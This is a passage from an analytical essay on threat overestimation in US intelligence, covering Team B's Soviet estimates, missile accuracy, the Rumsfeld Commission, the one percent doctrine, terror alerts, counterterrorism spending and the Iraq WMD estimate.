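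Team B's concern about mobile missiles was better founded. The SS-20, which could reach Europe and China, consisted of the first two stages of the SS-16, an ICBM. Adding the third stage would give it intercontinental range, and the two missiles looked alike under a cover. Nobody in the agencies doubted that this conversion was feasible, yet the estimates did not discuss it. Podvig found that in the mid-1970s Soviet planners wanted about 260 SS-16s by 1985, whereas the agencies expected the SS-16 only to replace the missiles in 60 existing silos. Team B was therefore closer than the agencies to what the Soviet Union then intended. But the SS-16 proved unsatisfactory, and Soviet negotiators agreed to give it up in the talks on SALT II, the arms control treaty of 1979. The agencies had forecast that the Soviet Union would probably give up the mobile version if the two sides reached such a treaty.

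### Missile accuracy and the "window of vulnerability"

Accuracy mattered more than any other item, because it determined whether Soviet missiles could destroy American ones in their silos. The usual measure is circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle in which half the warheads land, so a smaller figure means a more accurate missile. If a warhead destroys a silo whenever it lands within a distance R, its chance of doing so is:

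P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

Suppose R is 300 metres, every missile works and the Soviet Union aims two warheads at each silo. With a CEP of 250 metres, the attack destroys about 86% of the silos. At 400 metres it destroys 54%, and at 700 metres 22%.

In 1974 the Soviet Union began deploying missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target. According to Podvig, the agencies thought the missiles' circular error probable (CEP) was no better than about 470 metres, meaning that half the warheads would land within that distance of their targets. Team B's report said the agencies had underestimated Soviet progress, and left the details to the separate panel on accuracy. Estimates after 1976 generally put the CEP at about 400 metres. The Soviet records give 650 to 700 metres. The agencies had therefore overestimated the missiles' accuracy before Team B existed, and the later estimates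 overestimated it by more.

A second error had larger consequences. In October 1977 the Soviet Union began testing improved versions of these missiles, which the agencies apparently mistook for models they had not expected until the early to mid-1980s. The agencies estimated that the new versions had a CEP of 220 to 280 metres, while Soviet planners, using the flight tests, estimated 350 to 400 metres. The test flights covered about 6,300 kilometres, but Soviet and American missile bases were 8,000 to 9,000 kilometres apart, so the missiles might have been less accurate in a war. The Soviet Union did not deploy missiles with a CEP of 220 metres until 1988.

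The American figures led to the idea of a "window of vulnerability", a period in the 1980s when a Soviet attack could supposedly destroy nearly all American land-based missiles before replacements arrived. In 1978 the agencies projected that by 1988 no more than about 17 of 1,000 missiles would survive an attack with two warheads per silo. In 1981 they estimated that an attack could already destroy 75 to 80% of them. Podvig repeated the calculation using Soviet figures for accuracy, warhead yield and missile numbers. He found that it took until 1991 for the Soviet force to barely reach the capability the agencies had attributed to it in 1981.

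The agencies also overestimated the strength of Soviet silos, and so how many missiles would survive an American attack. They thought the silos could withstand pressures of 5,000 pounds per square inch, and in some cases 15,000 to 25,000. In fact, the strongest could withstand only 1,500, and in 1979 about two-fifths could withstand no more than 150.

Garthoff suggests that the agencies overrated Soviet accuracy in the late 1970s "perhaps in part in overcompensation" for having underrated it earlier in the decade. But for the missiles deployed from 1974, Podvig's figures show an overestimate from the start. The analysts may still have believed that their earlier estimates were too low, and that belief could have led them to overcorrect even though it was mistaken. However, the better-than-expected tests of 1977 and 1978, which Garthoff also cites, explain the later figures without any overcorrection.

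### What Team B made of missing evidence

American missile submarines were safe from a Soviet first strike as long as the Soviet navy could not find them in the open ocean. In every estimate from 1971 on, the agencies judged that it would not be able to do so within the forecast period. Team B pointed out that in the same estimates the agencies described a large and vigorous Soviet research programme and admitted serious gaps in American knowledge of it. Much of the programme concerned "non-acoustic" detection, which relies on magnetism, radar, lasers or a submarine's wake instead of sound. Team B reasonably complained that such a firm ten-year forecast needed better support.

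Nobody had seen a working system. Given the scale of the Soviet effort, the panel wrote, "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand." It suggested that the Soviet Union might have "in fact, deployed some operational non-acoustic systems" and might deploy more within a few years. It concluded that forecasting no success over the next ten years was "both unprudent and illogical".

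In this argument, the lack of a visible system is a reason to suspect a hidden one. Suppose an assessor starts with a 20% chance that a system is in service and thinks American intelligence would have an even chance of missing it. If there is no system, intelligence will find none, so finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 and lowers the chance that a system exists from 20% to about 11%. If the Soviet navy could hide the system perfectly, the ratio would be 1 and the chance would stay at 20%. The ratio cannot exceed 1, so finding nothing can never make a hidden system more likely.

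Heavy spending on research is a reason to start with a higher figure than 20%. But the more confidently an assessor expects that spending to have produced visible results by now, the more the lack of them should count as evidence against the system's existence. The panel did not consider the simplest explanation, that the research had not worked. It cited an American advance that doubled the range at which aircraft could detect submarines magnetically, to a mile or more. To find a submarine, an aircraft with that equipment would still have to pass within a mile or so of it.

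At the end of the passage, the panel retreated to saying that it could not forecast the chance of Soviet success but was certain the chance was not zero. The chance was not zero, but that is compatible with the "little potential" the agencies had found. The panel also asked for scientists with no stake in the result to review the evidence, much of which the US Navy kept under strict control.

Garthoff slightly misdescribes the passage when he writes that Team B found it ominous to have no intelligence on the development of such a capability. The panel said there was substantial intelligence on the research, and that the agencies had too few people able to understand it. It could not point to a working system.

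Team B's treatment of directed energy, meaning lasers and particle beams that might destroy missiles in flight, has a similar weakness. The panel admitted that American understanding of the technology was far from complete, which made Soviet progress hard to evaluate. It still inferred from the expense and vigour of the research that Soviet leaders expected success sooner than Americans did. The panel wrote that the scale of the effort was "difficult to overestimate", but Garthoff argues that the panel overestimated it.

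Team B also gave weight to an Air Force opinion that the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile, could intercept ballistic missiles. American analysts could not see why else the Soviet Union would spend so much on air defences that were ineffective against American heavy bombers. Garthoff points out that Soviet commanders also had to defend against the other air forces of the United States and its allies, from Europe to the Far East, and that the SA-5 made sense against those. Analysts who considered only the American bombers failed to imagine this innocent explanation.

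### Civil defence and the economy

The Soviet Union had a real civil defence programme, and US intelligence agencies had neglected it. In their December 1976 estimate, the agencies admitted that the programme was more extensive and better developed than they had understood, although the CIA had begun to re-examine the evidence before Team B criticised its work. Soviet planners hoped to keep casualties in a nuclear war below 10 million. Team B saw no reason why they could not keep losses to an acceptable level if current efforts continued. It relied partly on a 1969 Soviet manual and partly on supporting analyses from the US Strategic Air Command.

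Garthoff reports later CIA studies that gave much higher figures. If the Soviet Union made little or no preparation, an American attack would cause about 120 million immediate casualties, including 85 million deaths. Full use of urban shelters would reduce casualties to 100 million and deaths to 60 million. Evacuating the cities as well would reduce them to 40 million and 15 million. Nobody has been able to test these calculations, but even the most favourable result is four times the Soviet goal.

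Team B had good reason to question the agencies' work on the Soviet economy. The agencies had just doubled their estimate of Soviet military spending, and their estimators had written for years about competition between military and civilian needs without documenting it. But Team B then made the opposite claim, that the civilian economy had not constrained Soviet strategic forces at all and was unlikely to do so in the foreseeable future.

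According to Garthoff, Soviet leaders had just cut the growth of military spending when the panel wrote. The CIA kept estimating growth of 4 to 5% a year until 1982, when its analysts found that spending had grown by an average of about 2% a year since 1976 and that weapons purchases had grown almost not at all. Slower growth does not prove that consumers were competing successfully with the military for money. Podvig offers more direct evidence of a budget constraint, writing that the cost of converting silos was apparently the main limit on how many of the new multiple-warhead missiles the Soviet Union deployed.

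### Pipes's defence and the question of doctrine

Pipes, who had led the panel, defended it ten years later in *Team B* (1986), an article in the magazine *Commentary*. His argument is mainly about nuclear doctrine. He wrote that American scientists had persuaded their government that nuclear weapons could only deter, and had then assumed that Soviet leaders must think the same. But from the early 1960s, articles in Soviet military journals called nuclear weapons the key to victory and discussed pre-emptive strikes. Pipes took these articles as official statements because censors controlled every word. He added that the Soviet Union's air, missile and civil defences made no sense for a country content to remain vulnerable.

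War plans that became public after the Cold War give this argument some support. A Czechoslovak plan of 1964, for example, had Warsaw Pact armies advancing through West Germany into France, supported by many nuclear strikes. Podvig's account of the 1960s also supports Pipes's argument a little, since the missiles the Soviet Union built in that decade were so vulnerable that they were useful mainly in a first strike. The intelligence reviewers of 1977 had already accepted that Soviet planners did not think in terms of assured destruction.

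Team B was right that Soviet officers planned to fight a nuclear war if one came, and that American estimators had paid too little attention to this. But NATO also planned to use nuclear weapons in a European war, and such plans are not evidence that Soviet leaders expected to survive a nuclear exchange with the United States or were close to being able to win one.

The journals were less uniform than Pipes suggests. In 1961 the CIA had secret editions of *Military Thought*, the General Staff's journal, from a spy in Moscow. According to Garthoff, the estimators who used them found a lively dispute between officers who expected a long land war and others who expected the first nuclear exchange to decide the war. They also concluded that Soviet leaders did not regard general war as desirable.

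Pipes's argument about the weapons is the weakest part of his case. He claimed that the accuracy and carrying capacity of the new Soviet missiles "could have no other conceivable mission" than destroying the American deterrent. According to Soviet figures, the missiles were too inaccurate for that mission. Podvig also found that the Soviet Union added warheads to its missiles mainly for retaliation. In a dispute of the late 1960s and early 1970s known as the "small civil war", Soviet leaders had to choose between keeping their vulnerable missiles and building a force that could strike back after an attack. They chose the second and put multiple-warhead missiles in stronger silos. They later spent heavily on protecting the missiles' electronics against radiation and on command systems that would work during an attack. They dropped a plan for guided warheads, which would have greatly improved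 accuracy.

American intelligence had identified more than 700 Soviet facilities hardened against nuclear attack, about half of them for the high command, the General Staff and major headquarters. Team B called this programme clear evidence of a desire for a war-fighting capability, and took such protective measures as proof that the Soviet Union planned to fight and win a nuclear war. But a country that only wanted to retaliate would also need its commanders to survive the first attack, so the bunkers fit both intentions.

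Podvig's findings do support one of the panel's broader claims, that the Soviet build-up was not chiefly a reaction to American programmes. He attributes the build-up to the momentum of the arms industry, which the Soviet Union had no means of containing. Team B attributed it to a plan for superiority, and warned that within ten years Soviet leaders might expect enough superiority to challenge vital Western interests directly. The invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 seemed to confirm the prediction that the Soviet Union would act more boldly. But in 1981 Soviet intelligence began an unparalleled alert for a surprise American attack. The alert lasted for much of the decade and is hard to reconcile with confidence in superiority. By 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev was urging radical disarmament. Garthoff remarks that the agencies had needed a more imaginative "Team C", and in 1976 neither Team B nor the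 agencies gave much thought to the possibility that the Soviet Union would weaken and seek an end to the Cold War.

### What Team B changed

The two historians disagree about the panel's influence on later estimates. Garthoff thinks the panel had little influence beyond encouraging the heads of military intelligence, who already held similar views, and making some CIA statements about Soviet objectives more cautious and equivocal. Where later weapons estimates moved towards Team B's, he attributes the change to new evidence. Podvig writes that the panel influenced the estimates of Soviet intentions, and cites the February 1978 estimate, in which the agencies described the Soviet goal as being able to "fight, survive, and win a nuclear war".

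Similar wording does not show who influenced whom. George Keegan, the Air Force's intelligence chief, wrote the most alarmed dissent in the December 1976 estimate, and Team B's report thanks him for briefing the panel. As Garthoff says, the tests of 1977 and 1978 can account for the later and larger error about accuracy, but not for any revision the agencies made before those tests. Team B may have had some effect on such earlier revisions.

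The change best documented at the time was procedural. According to the CIA draft review, the Director of Central Intelligence promised the Advisory Board early in 1977 that estimators would clearly label any judgement about how American and Soviet forces would fare against each other, and would give its basis. Team B had complained that the basis was often missing. Changes to the substance of the estimates were less lasting. In the March 1980 estimate, the CIA's text again described the two sides as roughly equal and deterred by each other, with the military agencies dissenting.

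The claim that Team B changed defence policy rests mostly on the fact that the changes came after its report. Pipes opens his article with a remark by Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's defence secretary, that anyone in his position who did not prepare to prevail in a nuclear war should be impeached. Pipes presents Team B as part of the background to that change in thinking. Podvig shows that fear of the window of vulnerability helped win support for the MX missile, a new submarine missile and eventually Reagan's missile defence programme. But the agencies' own accuracy figures helped make that fear credible, as did the panel's friends in public life. When Pipes joined the National Security Council staff in 1981, he asked what the CIA had done with the report, but the new administration did not pursue the matter.

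The scare ended with a better estimate of Soviet missile accuracy. In 1983 a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft pointed out that submarines and bombers would survive even if the land-based missiles did not, and recommended putting the MX missile in the existing silos. Early in 1984 the intelligence agencies reassessed Soviet accuracy, and in their next estimate they judged that the silos would not be in danger until the early 1990s.

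### The agencies' record by their own count

The CIA examined its forecasts in April 1989, in *Intelligence Forecasts of Soviet Intercontinental Attack Forces*. Garthoff and Podvig both draw on the results:

- In every annual estimate from 1974 to 1986, the agencies overestimated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its strategic forces.
- They overestimated the initial deployment of 10 out of 17 new or improved systems, and underestimated one.
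- In 1974 they projected 7,000 to 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s, and between 1975 and 1979 they projected 6,500 to 9,000. The Soviet plan was for 6,200 to 6,500.
- In 1975 they expected the Soviet Union to replace 94% of its old heavy bombers by 1985. It replaced about 15%, with newer versions of an old model.

The run of overestimates began in 1974, a year before Anderson's letter to President Ford, so Team B cannot have started it. The timing is consistent with an overcorrection by the agencies themselves, and Garthoff argues that their low forecasts of the 1960s left them more worried about Soviet forces in the 1970s. It is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that the estimators saw two decades of steady growth and expected it to continue, while Soviet planners meant to stop at a certain number of warheads. Analysts could have made that mistake even if they had never underestimated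 Soviet forces.

### A second outside challenge: the Rumsfeld Commission

In 1998 another group of outsiders told the agencies that they were too complacent, this time about smaller states' missiles. The agencies had judged in 1995 that, for the next fifteen years, no country beyond the established nuclear powers would acquire a missile able to reach the 48 contiguous American states. Congress, where many members wanted a national missile defence, set up a commission under Donald Rumsfeld, who had been defence secretary during the Team B exercise. Wolfowitz served on both Team B and the commission. The commission also included critics of missile defence, such as the physicist Richard Garwin, and its report was unanimous.

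The commissioners concluded in July 1998 that North Korea or Iran could threaten the United States with a ballistic missile within about five years of deciding to do so, and Iraq within ten. They said the United States might not know about the decision for several of those years, so it could have little or no warning before the missile was ready. On 31 August North Korea launched a three-stage rocket over Japan but failed to put a satellite into orbit. The agencies had not expected the third stage. The launch supported the commission's point about warning, but it was much weaker evidence that a working intercontinental missile was five years away.

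In their next major estimate, in 1999, the agencies paid more attention to what countries could build, as distinct from what they were likely to build. One agency objected that this gave too much credence to missiles that might prove implausible. The agencies also judged that the United States would most likely face an ICBM threat from North Korea by 2015.

North Korea first flew an ICBM in July 2017, nineteen years after the commission reported. Iran had not flown one by then, and Iraq never did. The 1995 forecast, which ran to 2010, proved correct. The commissioners had counted their five years from a decision whose date nobody outside North Korea knew, so no wait, however long, could strictly prove them wrong.

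## The one percent doctrine after 11 September 2001

Three years after the Rumsfeld Commission warned about missiles from small states, nineteen men from al-Qaeda hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. *Foresight—and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, divides the government's failures into those of imagination, policy, capabilities and management.

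The 9/11 Commission used "failure of imagination" chiefly to mean that officials who knew al-Qaeda was dangerous did not grasp how many people it might kill, or how soon. Al-Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans before the attacks. The last National Intelligence Estimate on terrorism before then, a 1997 update, mentioned Osama bin Laden in three sentences and did not mention al-Qaeda. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, pressed the issue harder than almost anyone. Yet a week before the attacks, he wrote to Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, asking her to imagine the day after a strike that left "hundreds" dead.

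Several officials had considered that terrorists might use an airliner as a weapon. In August 1999 analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among al-Qaeda's options. They judged it unlikely because dead hijackers could not bargain for the release of prisoners. Military planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas crashed into the Pentagon, but dropped the idea because they thought it unrealistic and a distraction from their main scenario, a war in Korea. The 9/11 Commission concluded that such an attack was "imaginable, and imagined". But the CIA wrote no analysis of how a hijacking might unfold, and nobody in the government took responsibility for working out what to do about one.

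The intelligence agencies already had a method for this, which they had developed after Pearl Harbor and used mainly on the Soviet Union. The commissioners proposed applying its four steps to terrorism, to make imagination routine:

1. Think about how an enemy might launch a surprise attack.
2. Identify telltale indicators of the most dangerous possibilities.
3. Collect intelligence on those indicators where feasible.
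4. Adopt defences against the most dangerous possibilities, or at least ones that give earlier warning.

An analyst who thought through an attack from al-Qaeda's point of view would soon have seen that the plotters needed someone who could fly a large jet and was willing to die, which made flight training a warning sign. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Arizona reported that possible terrorists were interested in aircraft training, and in August the authorities arrested Zacarias Moussaoui after he behaved suspiciously at a Minnesota flight school. The CIA's director heard about the arrest under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". The news had no effect because nobody was looking for that kind of information.

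The second and third steps would have helped analysts tell real warnings from false ones, but lowering the threshold for warnings would have done little to help. Clarke testified that the government already received tens of thousands of warnings, probably hundreds of thousands, and that one about suicide hijacking would have been hard to spot. The commissioners knew in hindsight which indicator mattered. Analysts in 1999 would also have drawn up indicators for truck bombs, boats and poisons, and flight training might have been far down the list.

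The commissioners found one important exception to this neglect. Analysts had regularly applied the method to al-Qaeda's efforts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best-known policy change after the attacks also concerned this kind of danger.

### The briefing of November 2001

The journalist Ron Suskind described the origin of the "one percent doctrine" in his 2006 book of that name, and read the passage aloud in a PBS NewsHour interview, *The One Percent Doctrine*. In November 2001 George Tenet, the CIA's director, told Rice and Vice President Dick Cheney in the White House Situation Room that bin Laden had met Pakistani nuclear scientists in Kandahar, Afghanistan, a few weeks before the attacks. Cheney said the country had to find a new way to deal with a "low-probability, high-impact event", according to the introduction to *The Untold Story of al-Qaeda's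 Plot to Attack the Subway*, a magazine extract from Suskind's book. His answer was that if there was a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda to build or develop a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty ...".

These words come from Suskind's reporting. Tenet's memoir supports the account of the campfire that Cheney heard, but it is not evidence of how he answered. According to Dawn's *Al Qaeda desperate to acquire N-bomb*, Tenet wrote that a Western intelligence service told the CIA that two scientists, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood and Chaudhri Abdul Majeed, had discussed with al-Qaeda how to build a nuclear device.

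Cheney had grounds for alarm. Both scientists had worked for Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission, and Pakistan had detained them on 23 October at American request, according to exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* (2002). Tenet also wrote that al-Qaeda was trying to buy three Russian nuclear devices on the black market while President Putin could not account for all of Russia's weapons (The Washington Times, 2007).

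Cheney's rule was about how the government should respond to a threat. A CIA analyst could still report a 1% chance while the government acted as though it were 100%. Followed literally, the rule is not threat inflation, because it lowers the probability at which officials act without changing the analysts' estimate. But a government has to justify drastic action, and a 1% chance is a poor argument to put to Congress or the public. The rule therefore gives officials a reason to describe threats as more likely than their analysts do.

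The doctrine looks more like overcorrection than Team B's report does. Cheney was in office before the attacks, announced the rule two months after them and described it as a new way of thinking. But some of the attitude behind it was older. In *Doctrinal Errors*, an interview in The American Prospect, Suskind said Cheney had thought for many years about expanding the president's powers and the attacks gave him the opportunity. Suskind also said the rule made "mere suspicion" the standard for using American power and guided policy for years, but this doesn't establish how far it affected the Iraq weapons estimate.

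### What a 1% threat justifies

The size of the possible loss is a good argument for the rule. *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (Mueller and Stewart, 2014) cites an estimate that a nuclear explosion at Grand Central Station in New York would cost $5 trillion. A 1% chance of that is an expected loss of $50 billion. Cheney was right that a government should not wait to respond until the evidence shows that such a threat is more likely real than not. He also had reason to distrust low estimates of a threat's probability, since analysts had recently called suicide hijacking unlikely. A blunt rule can also make a slow bureaucracy act. The 9/11 commissioners observed that it is hardest to mount a major effort while a problem still seems minor, and that by the time everyone can see the danger it may be too late.

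These points justify acting on a 1% chance, but they do not justify treating it as a certainty. Expected value, which weights each outcome by its probability, gives a simple test. A response is worth its cost when

p × L × e > C

where p is the probability of the threat, L is the loss it would cause, e is the share of that loss the response would prevent, and C is the cost of the response. Suppose the loss is 1,000 and the response would prevent half of it. A 1% threat then justifies spending up to 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 5. If officials treat the threat as certain, they will spend up to 500.

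This gap remains when the loss is greater. If the loss is 100,000, a 1% chance justifies spending 500, but the rule allows 50,000. The rule does no harm if the response costs less than the expected-value test allows. The effort of questioning two retired scientists is tiny compared with the loss of a city, so Cheney's rule and the expected-value test both support it. They give different results for responses that cost between 5 and 500 in the earlier example, and a war may well fall in that range.

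In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described the doctrine as one of a family of "Precautionary Principles" that focus on the worst outcome. Jeremy Waldron, a philosopher of law, reviewed the book in the London Review of Books in April 2008. By his account, Sunstein's main objection is that the doctrine leaves out the harm the response may do. Sunstein calls such harms "substitute risks", and most of his examples come from regulation, such as patients who die while officials test a new drug. Waldron applied the point to Iraq, where the United States acted to avert a possible catastrophe and caused tens or hundreds of thousands of deaths. Domestic precautions can also cause deaths. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* includes an estimated 2,300 deaths by the end of 2003 among the costs of the fear of flying and extra passenger screening,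 presumably because people drove instead.

Once officials count such harms, the rule contradicts itself. If an invasion meant to prevent one catastrophe has a 1% chance of starting a wider one, the rule treats both as certain, and so both requires and forbids the invasion. Waldron saw a similar difficulty with torture. Many people who oppose torture make an exception for a prisoner who certainly knows where a nuclear bomb is about to explode. Under Cheney's rule, a small chance that the bomb exists and that the prisoner knows about it is enough to justify torture, so the exception covers almost any suspect.

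The government also faces many unlikely threats at once. Out of 100 separate threats with a 1% chance each, about one should be real, and the chance that at least one is real is 63%, which is a good reason to worry about the whole group. On the figures above, responding to all 100 is worth 500 in total, but officials who treat each threat as certain will be willing to spend 50,000. They will run out of money, soldiers or attention first, and the rule gives them no way to choose between a 1% threat and a 90% threat with the same possible loss.

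For the same reason, evidence rarely changes the decision. An assessor who starts with even odds needs evidence about a hundred times more probable without the threat than with it to bring the chance below 1%, and intelligence is rarely that good. Officials who follow the rule also have little reason to look for such evidence. Suppose that in the example the response costs 100 and an investigation that would settle whether the threat is real costs 1. Responding at once costs 100 for an expected benefit of 5. Investigating first, and responding only if the threat is real, costs 2 on average for the same benefit. But officials who treat the threat as certain would consider the investigation a waste of money.

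Sometimes there is no time to investigate, and some losses are irreversible. A government can recover money wasted on guards, but nobody can restore a destroyed city. When people expect to learn more later, it is rational to spend extra now to prevent a permanent loss in the meantime. AI developers also use this argument for precautionary thresholds. It is the best reply to the expected-value test, and it is a reason to set L higher. If irreversibility makes the loss five times as bad, the justified spending rises from 5 to 25, still far below the 2,500 that the rule would allow. Many responses are also irreversible, especially those that kill people. The argument therefore supports reversible precautions, such as watching scientists and guarding nuclear material, much better than it supports invasions.

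Waldron also thought that Sunstein gave little sustained attention to who bears the costs. He cited Sunstein's defence of the American refusal to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, a defence that counted only costs and benefits to Americans. The complaint applies to any use of the test above. An American calculation that left out Iraqi deaths would greatly understate the harm done by the invasion.

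### The colour-coded alerts

On 12 March 2002 Tom Ridge, the president's homeland security adviser, announced a public alert system with five levels, from green to red. It started at yellow, the middle level, which meant an "elevated" risk of attack. The level first rose to orange, or "high", on 10 September 2002. According to the Department of Homeland Security's *Chronology of Changes to the Homeland Security Advisory System*, a senior al-Qaeda prisoner had spoken of attacks timed for the anniversary, and officials believed that cells in South Asia were preparing car bombs against American facilities.

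The political scientists Shapiro and Cohen reviewed the alert system's record in 2007. Officials had never lowered the national level below yellow. They had raised it to orange eight times, and none of those alerts ended because the authorities had broken up a terrorist cell. One alert, in August 2004, preceded arrests in London, but there is no evidence that it led to them. These figures do not prove that all eight were false alarms because, as Shapiro and Cohen point out, a successful alert may result in no attack, and the public then cannot tell whether the warning was accurate.

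The alerts were hard to judge because the presidential directive that set up the alert system combined the probability of an attack with its gravity, and did not say how probable or grave an attack had to be for the risk to count as "high". An earlier government plan, from January 2001, had described the kinds of intelligence that would trigger each of its threat levels.

False alarms and vague warnings weakened the response to terror alerts. The Phoenix police put officers on twelve-hour shifts for the first orange alert, but not for later ones. In a 2003 poll, only 9% of respondents said they had changed their routines because of the alerts. In September of that year the Department of Homeland Security raised its threshold, saying it would go to orange only on "credible, detailed evidence of an imminent attack". Tetlock and Mellers predict this kind of reversal after a run of false positives.

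The higher threshold did not prevent the worst error. In December 2003 Ridge raised the level to orange, citing "credible sources", and the authorities had almost 30 international flights cancelled. Eighteen months later, *Bogus analysis led to terror alert in Dec. 2003* (Myers and Roston, 2005) reported that, according to senior officials, the key information came from a mistaken CIA analysis. Analysts believed they had found flight numbers, dates and map coordinates hidden in al-Jazeera's television headlines, according to Younge's *CIA blunder on al-Jazeera terror messages*. The supposed targets included the White House and Tappahannock, Virginia, a town of 2,000 people. According to PBS's summary of an account by the journalist James Risen, French engineers found that the broadcast images had too few pixels to hold such messages.

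Anyone applying the September standard would still have raised the alert, because the false messages looked credible and detailed. A better test of the evidence would have prevented the error, and the French engineers showed that one was possible. The CIA's analysts seem to have believed the messages, so the false positive arose in assessing the threat. Cheney's rule concerned how to respond to a threat, so it cannot fully explain the error. Fear of missing a second attack may have made officials slower to check.

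Politics also affected the alerts. In February 2003 the administration lowered the alert level to yellow, partly so that it could raise it again when the war with Iraq began without having to go to red. Shapiro and Cohen cite research which found that major terror warnings raised President Bush's approval rating by 2.75%, though this does not show that anyone issued a warning for that purpose. Ridge said in 2005, after leaving office, that others had sometimes been "really aggressive" about raising the level when his department saw little reason to. They may have wanted votes or feared being blamed for another miss.

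In 2011 the department dropped its colour-coded alerts, which its secretary, Janet Napolitano, said had "faded in utility" (Los Angeles Times, 2011). According to Sacramento County's *The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)*, alerts under the new system expire unless officials extend them. Officials issued none in the system's first four years, according to Grossman's *The Problem of Warning* (2015), so there was no alert before the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013. The lack of an alert would be a fault in the system only if officials had specific information about the plot and did not pass it on.

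### Whether the spending was worth it

In 2010 a National Research Council committee reported that it could find no adequate method of risk analysis behind the Department of Homeland Security's decisions on terrorism, though it praised the department's work on natural disasters. The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart tried to supply the missing calculation. *Counterterrorism Security Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Schneier, 2011) reproduces the abstract of an earlier work, where they accused officials of "probability neglect". They meant that officials focused on worst cases and added probabilities that they should have multiplied. A plot that needs several steps succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

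Mueller and Stewart's test uses the four quantities in the formula above but works backwards from the cost. They estimate that annual domestic spending on counterterrorism rose by $75 billion after 2001, from about $25 billion. They assume that the older measures and a more watchful public would prevent 45% of the losses from terrorism, and that the new spending prevents another 50%. They then calculate how many attacks would have to occur each year without any security measures for the extra spending to break even.

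| Attack | Estimated loss | Attacks a year needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 300 |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 |
| 11 September 2001 | $200 billion | 0.75 |
| Nuclear bomb at a major port | $1 trillion | 0.15 |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station | $5 trillion | 0.03 |

Mueller and Stewart compare these figures with the 54 known cases of Islamist plots or attacks inside the United States in the twelve years after 2001. The attacks killed 19 people, and most of the plotters had modest plans or little ability. Mueller and Stewart conclude that the increase was probably too large.

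They answer the claim that the authorities stopped many plots in secret by pointing out that police agencies usually publicise their successes, and that a *Washington Post* reporter who asked officials for examples received none. They answer the claim that security deterred other terrorists by arguing that a determined killer can easily find an unguarded target, and that there were few plots even in the first months after the attacks, before most of the new measures were in place. Some people think that deaths from terrorism should count for more than other deaths, and a study for the department suggested counting them double. This makes little difference to the estimated loss from the largest attack, since deaths account for only $20 billion of the $200 billion lost in 2001.

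Mueller and Stewart's percentages for risk reduction are assumptions, but they are generous to the new spending. Even if the spending prevented every attack, it would have to stop 150 a year on the scale of the Boston bombing to justify its cost. The case for the spending is stronger for nuclear terrorism. An official who believed that terrorists had a 3% chance each year of destroying the area around Grand Central Station, and that the new spending would halve that chance, could justify the whole $75 billion. Mueller and Stewart think the likelihood is very small, but twelve years without such an attack can't settle the matter, because even at 3% a year there would be a 69% chance of that happening.

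A better objection to the nuclear argument is that much of the spending could not have prevented a nuclear attack. Airport body scanners detect weapons and explosives that passengers carry, but would not stop a bomb in a ship. Mueller and Stewart therefore also judge each measure separately. Hardened cockpit doors appear to be worth their cost. The $3 billion a year that the FBI spends on counterterrorism would be worthwhile if, once every 60 years, it reduced the damage from an attack on the scale of 2001 by 90%. Air marshals and body scanners together cost nearly as much, but Mueller and Stewart find that these measures reduce the risk by a negligible amount.

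## Why the Iraq estimate failed, and whether the remedies work

In the estimate of October 2002, the American intelligence agencies stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion of March 2003, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons and found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme. In February 2004 President Bush appointed the WMD Commission to find out why the agencies had been wrong. Its chairmen were Laurence Silberman, a Republican judge, and Charles Robb, a former Democratic senator. The commission's unanimous *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons.

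Investigators and scholars have attributed the Iraq estimate's failure to overcorrection after an earlier missed threat, careless analysis, pressure from policymakers and Saddam Hussein's behaviour. All four contributed, but they explain different parts of the error.

### Overcorrection for 1991

In November 1990 the agencies judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that it had been much closer. The commissioners wrote that analysts, shaken by this mistake, were determined not to repeat it. Saddam's obstruction of United Nations weapons inspectors and the 2001 attacks made them more determined, and together these experiences "contributed decisively" to the estimate.

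The case that the agencies overcorrected is stronger here than it was for Team B, whose members had been pessimists all along. The agencies had judged Iraq differently before the miss. Afterwards, according to the WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, analysts began to require proof that Iraq did not have weapons. CIA nuclear analysts said that only a very well-placed and reliable source could have persuaded them that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme. They often attributed contrary evidence to Iraqi deception.

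Analysts learned in 1991 that Iraq could hide a large weapons programme. This gave them good reason to start with a higher probability that one existed and to be less reassured when a search found nothing. But they also treated missing evidence as a sign of successful concealment, as Team B had done with Soviet submarine detection. As a result, they needed less evidence to conclude that Iraq had a programme, and they became worse at telling a hidden programme from no programme.

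Through the mid-1990s the agencies judged that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear programme, and in October 1997 their joint committee on nuclear intelligence still had "no firm evidence" of a restart. If the shock of 1991 had been enough to produce a false positive, it should have done so by then. Between 1997 and 2002 the inspectors left Iraq, Iraq tried to buy aluminium tubes that most agencies thought were for centrifuges to enrich uranium, and al-Qaeda attacked the United States. The shock of 1991 made analysts more willing to believe bad evidence, but they did not make the error until they had such evidence.

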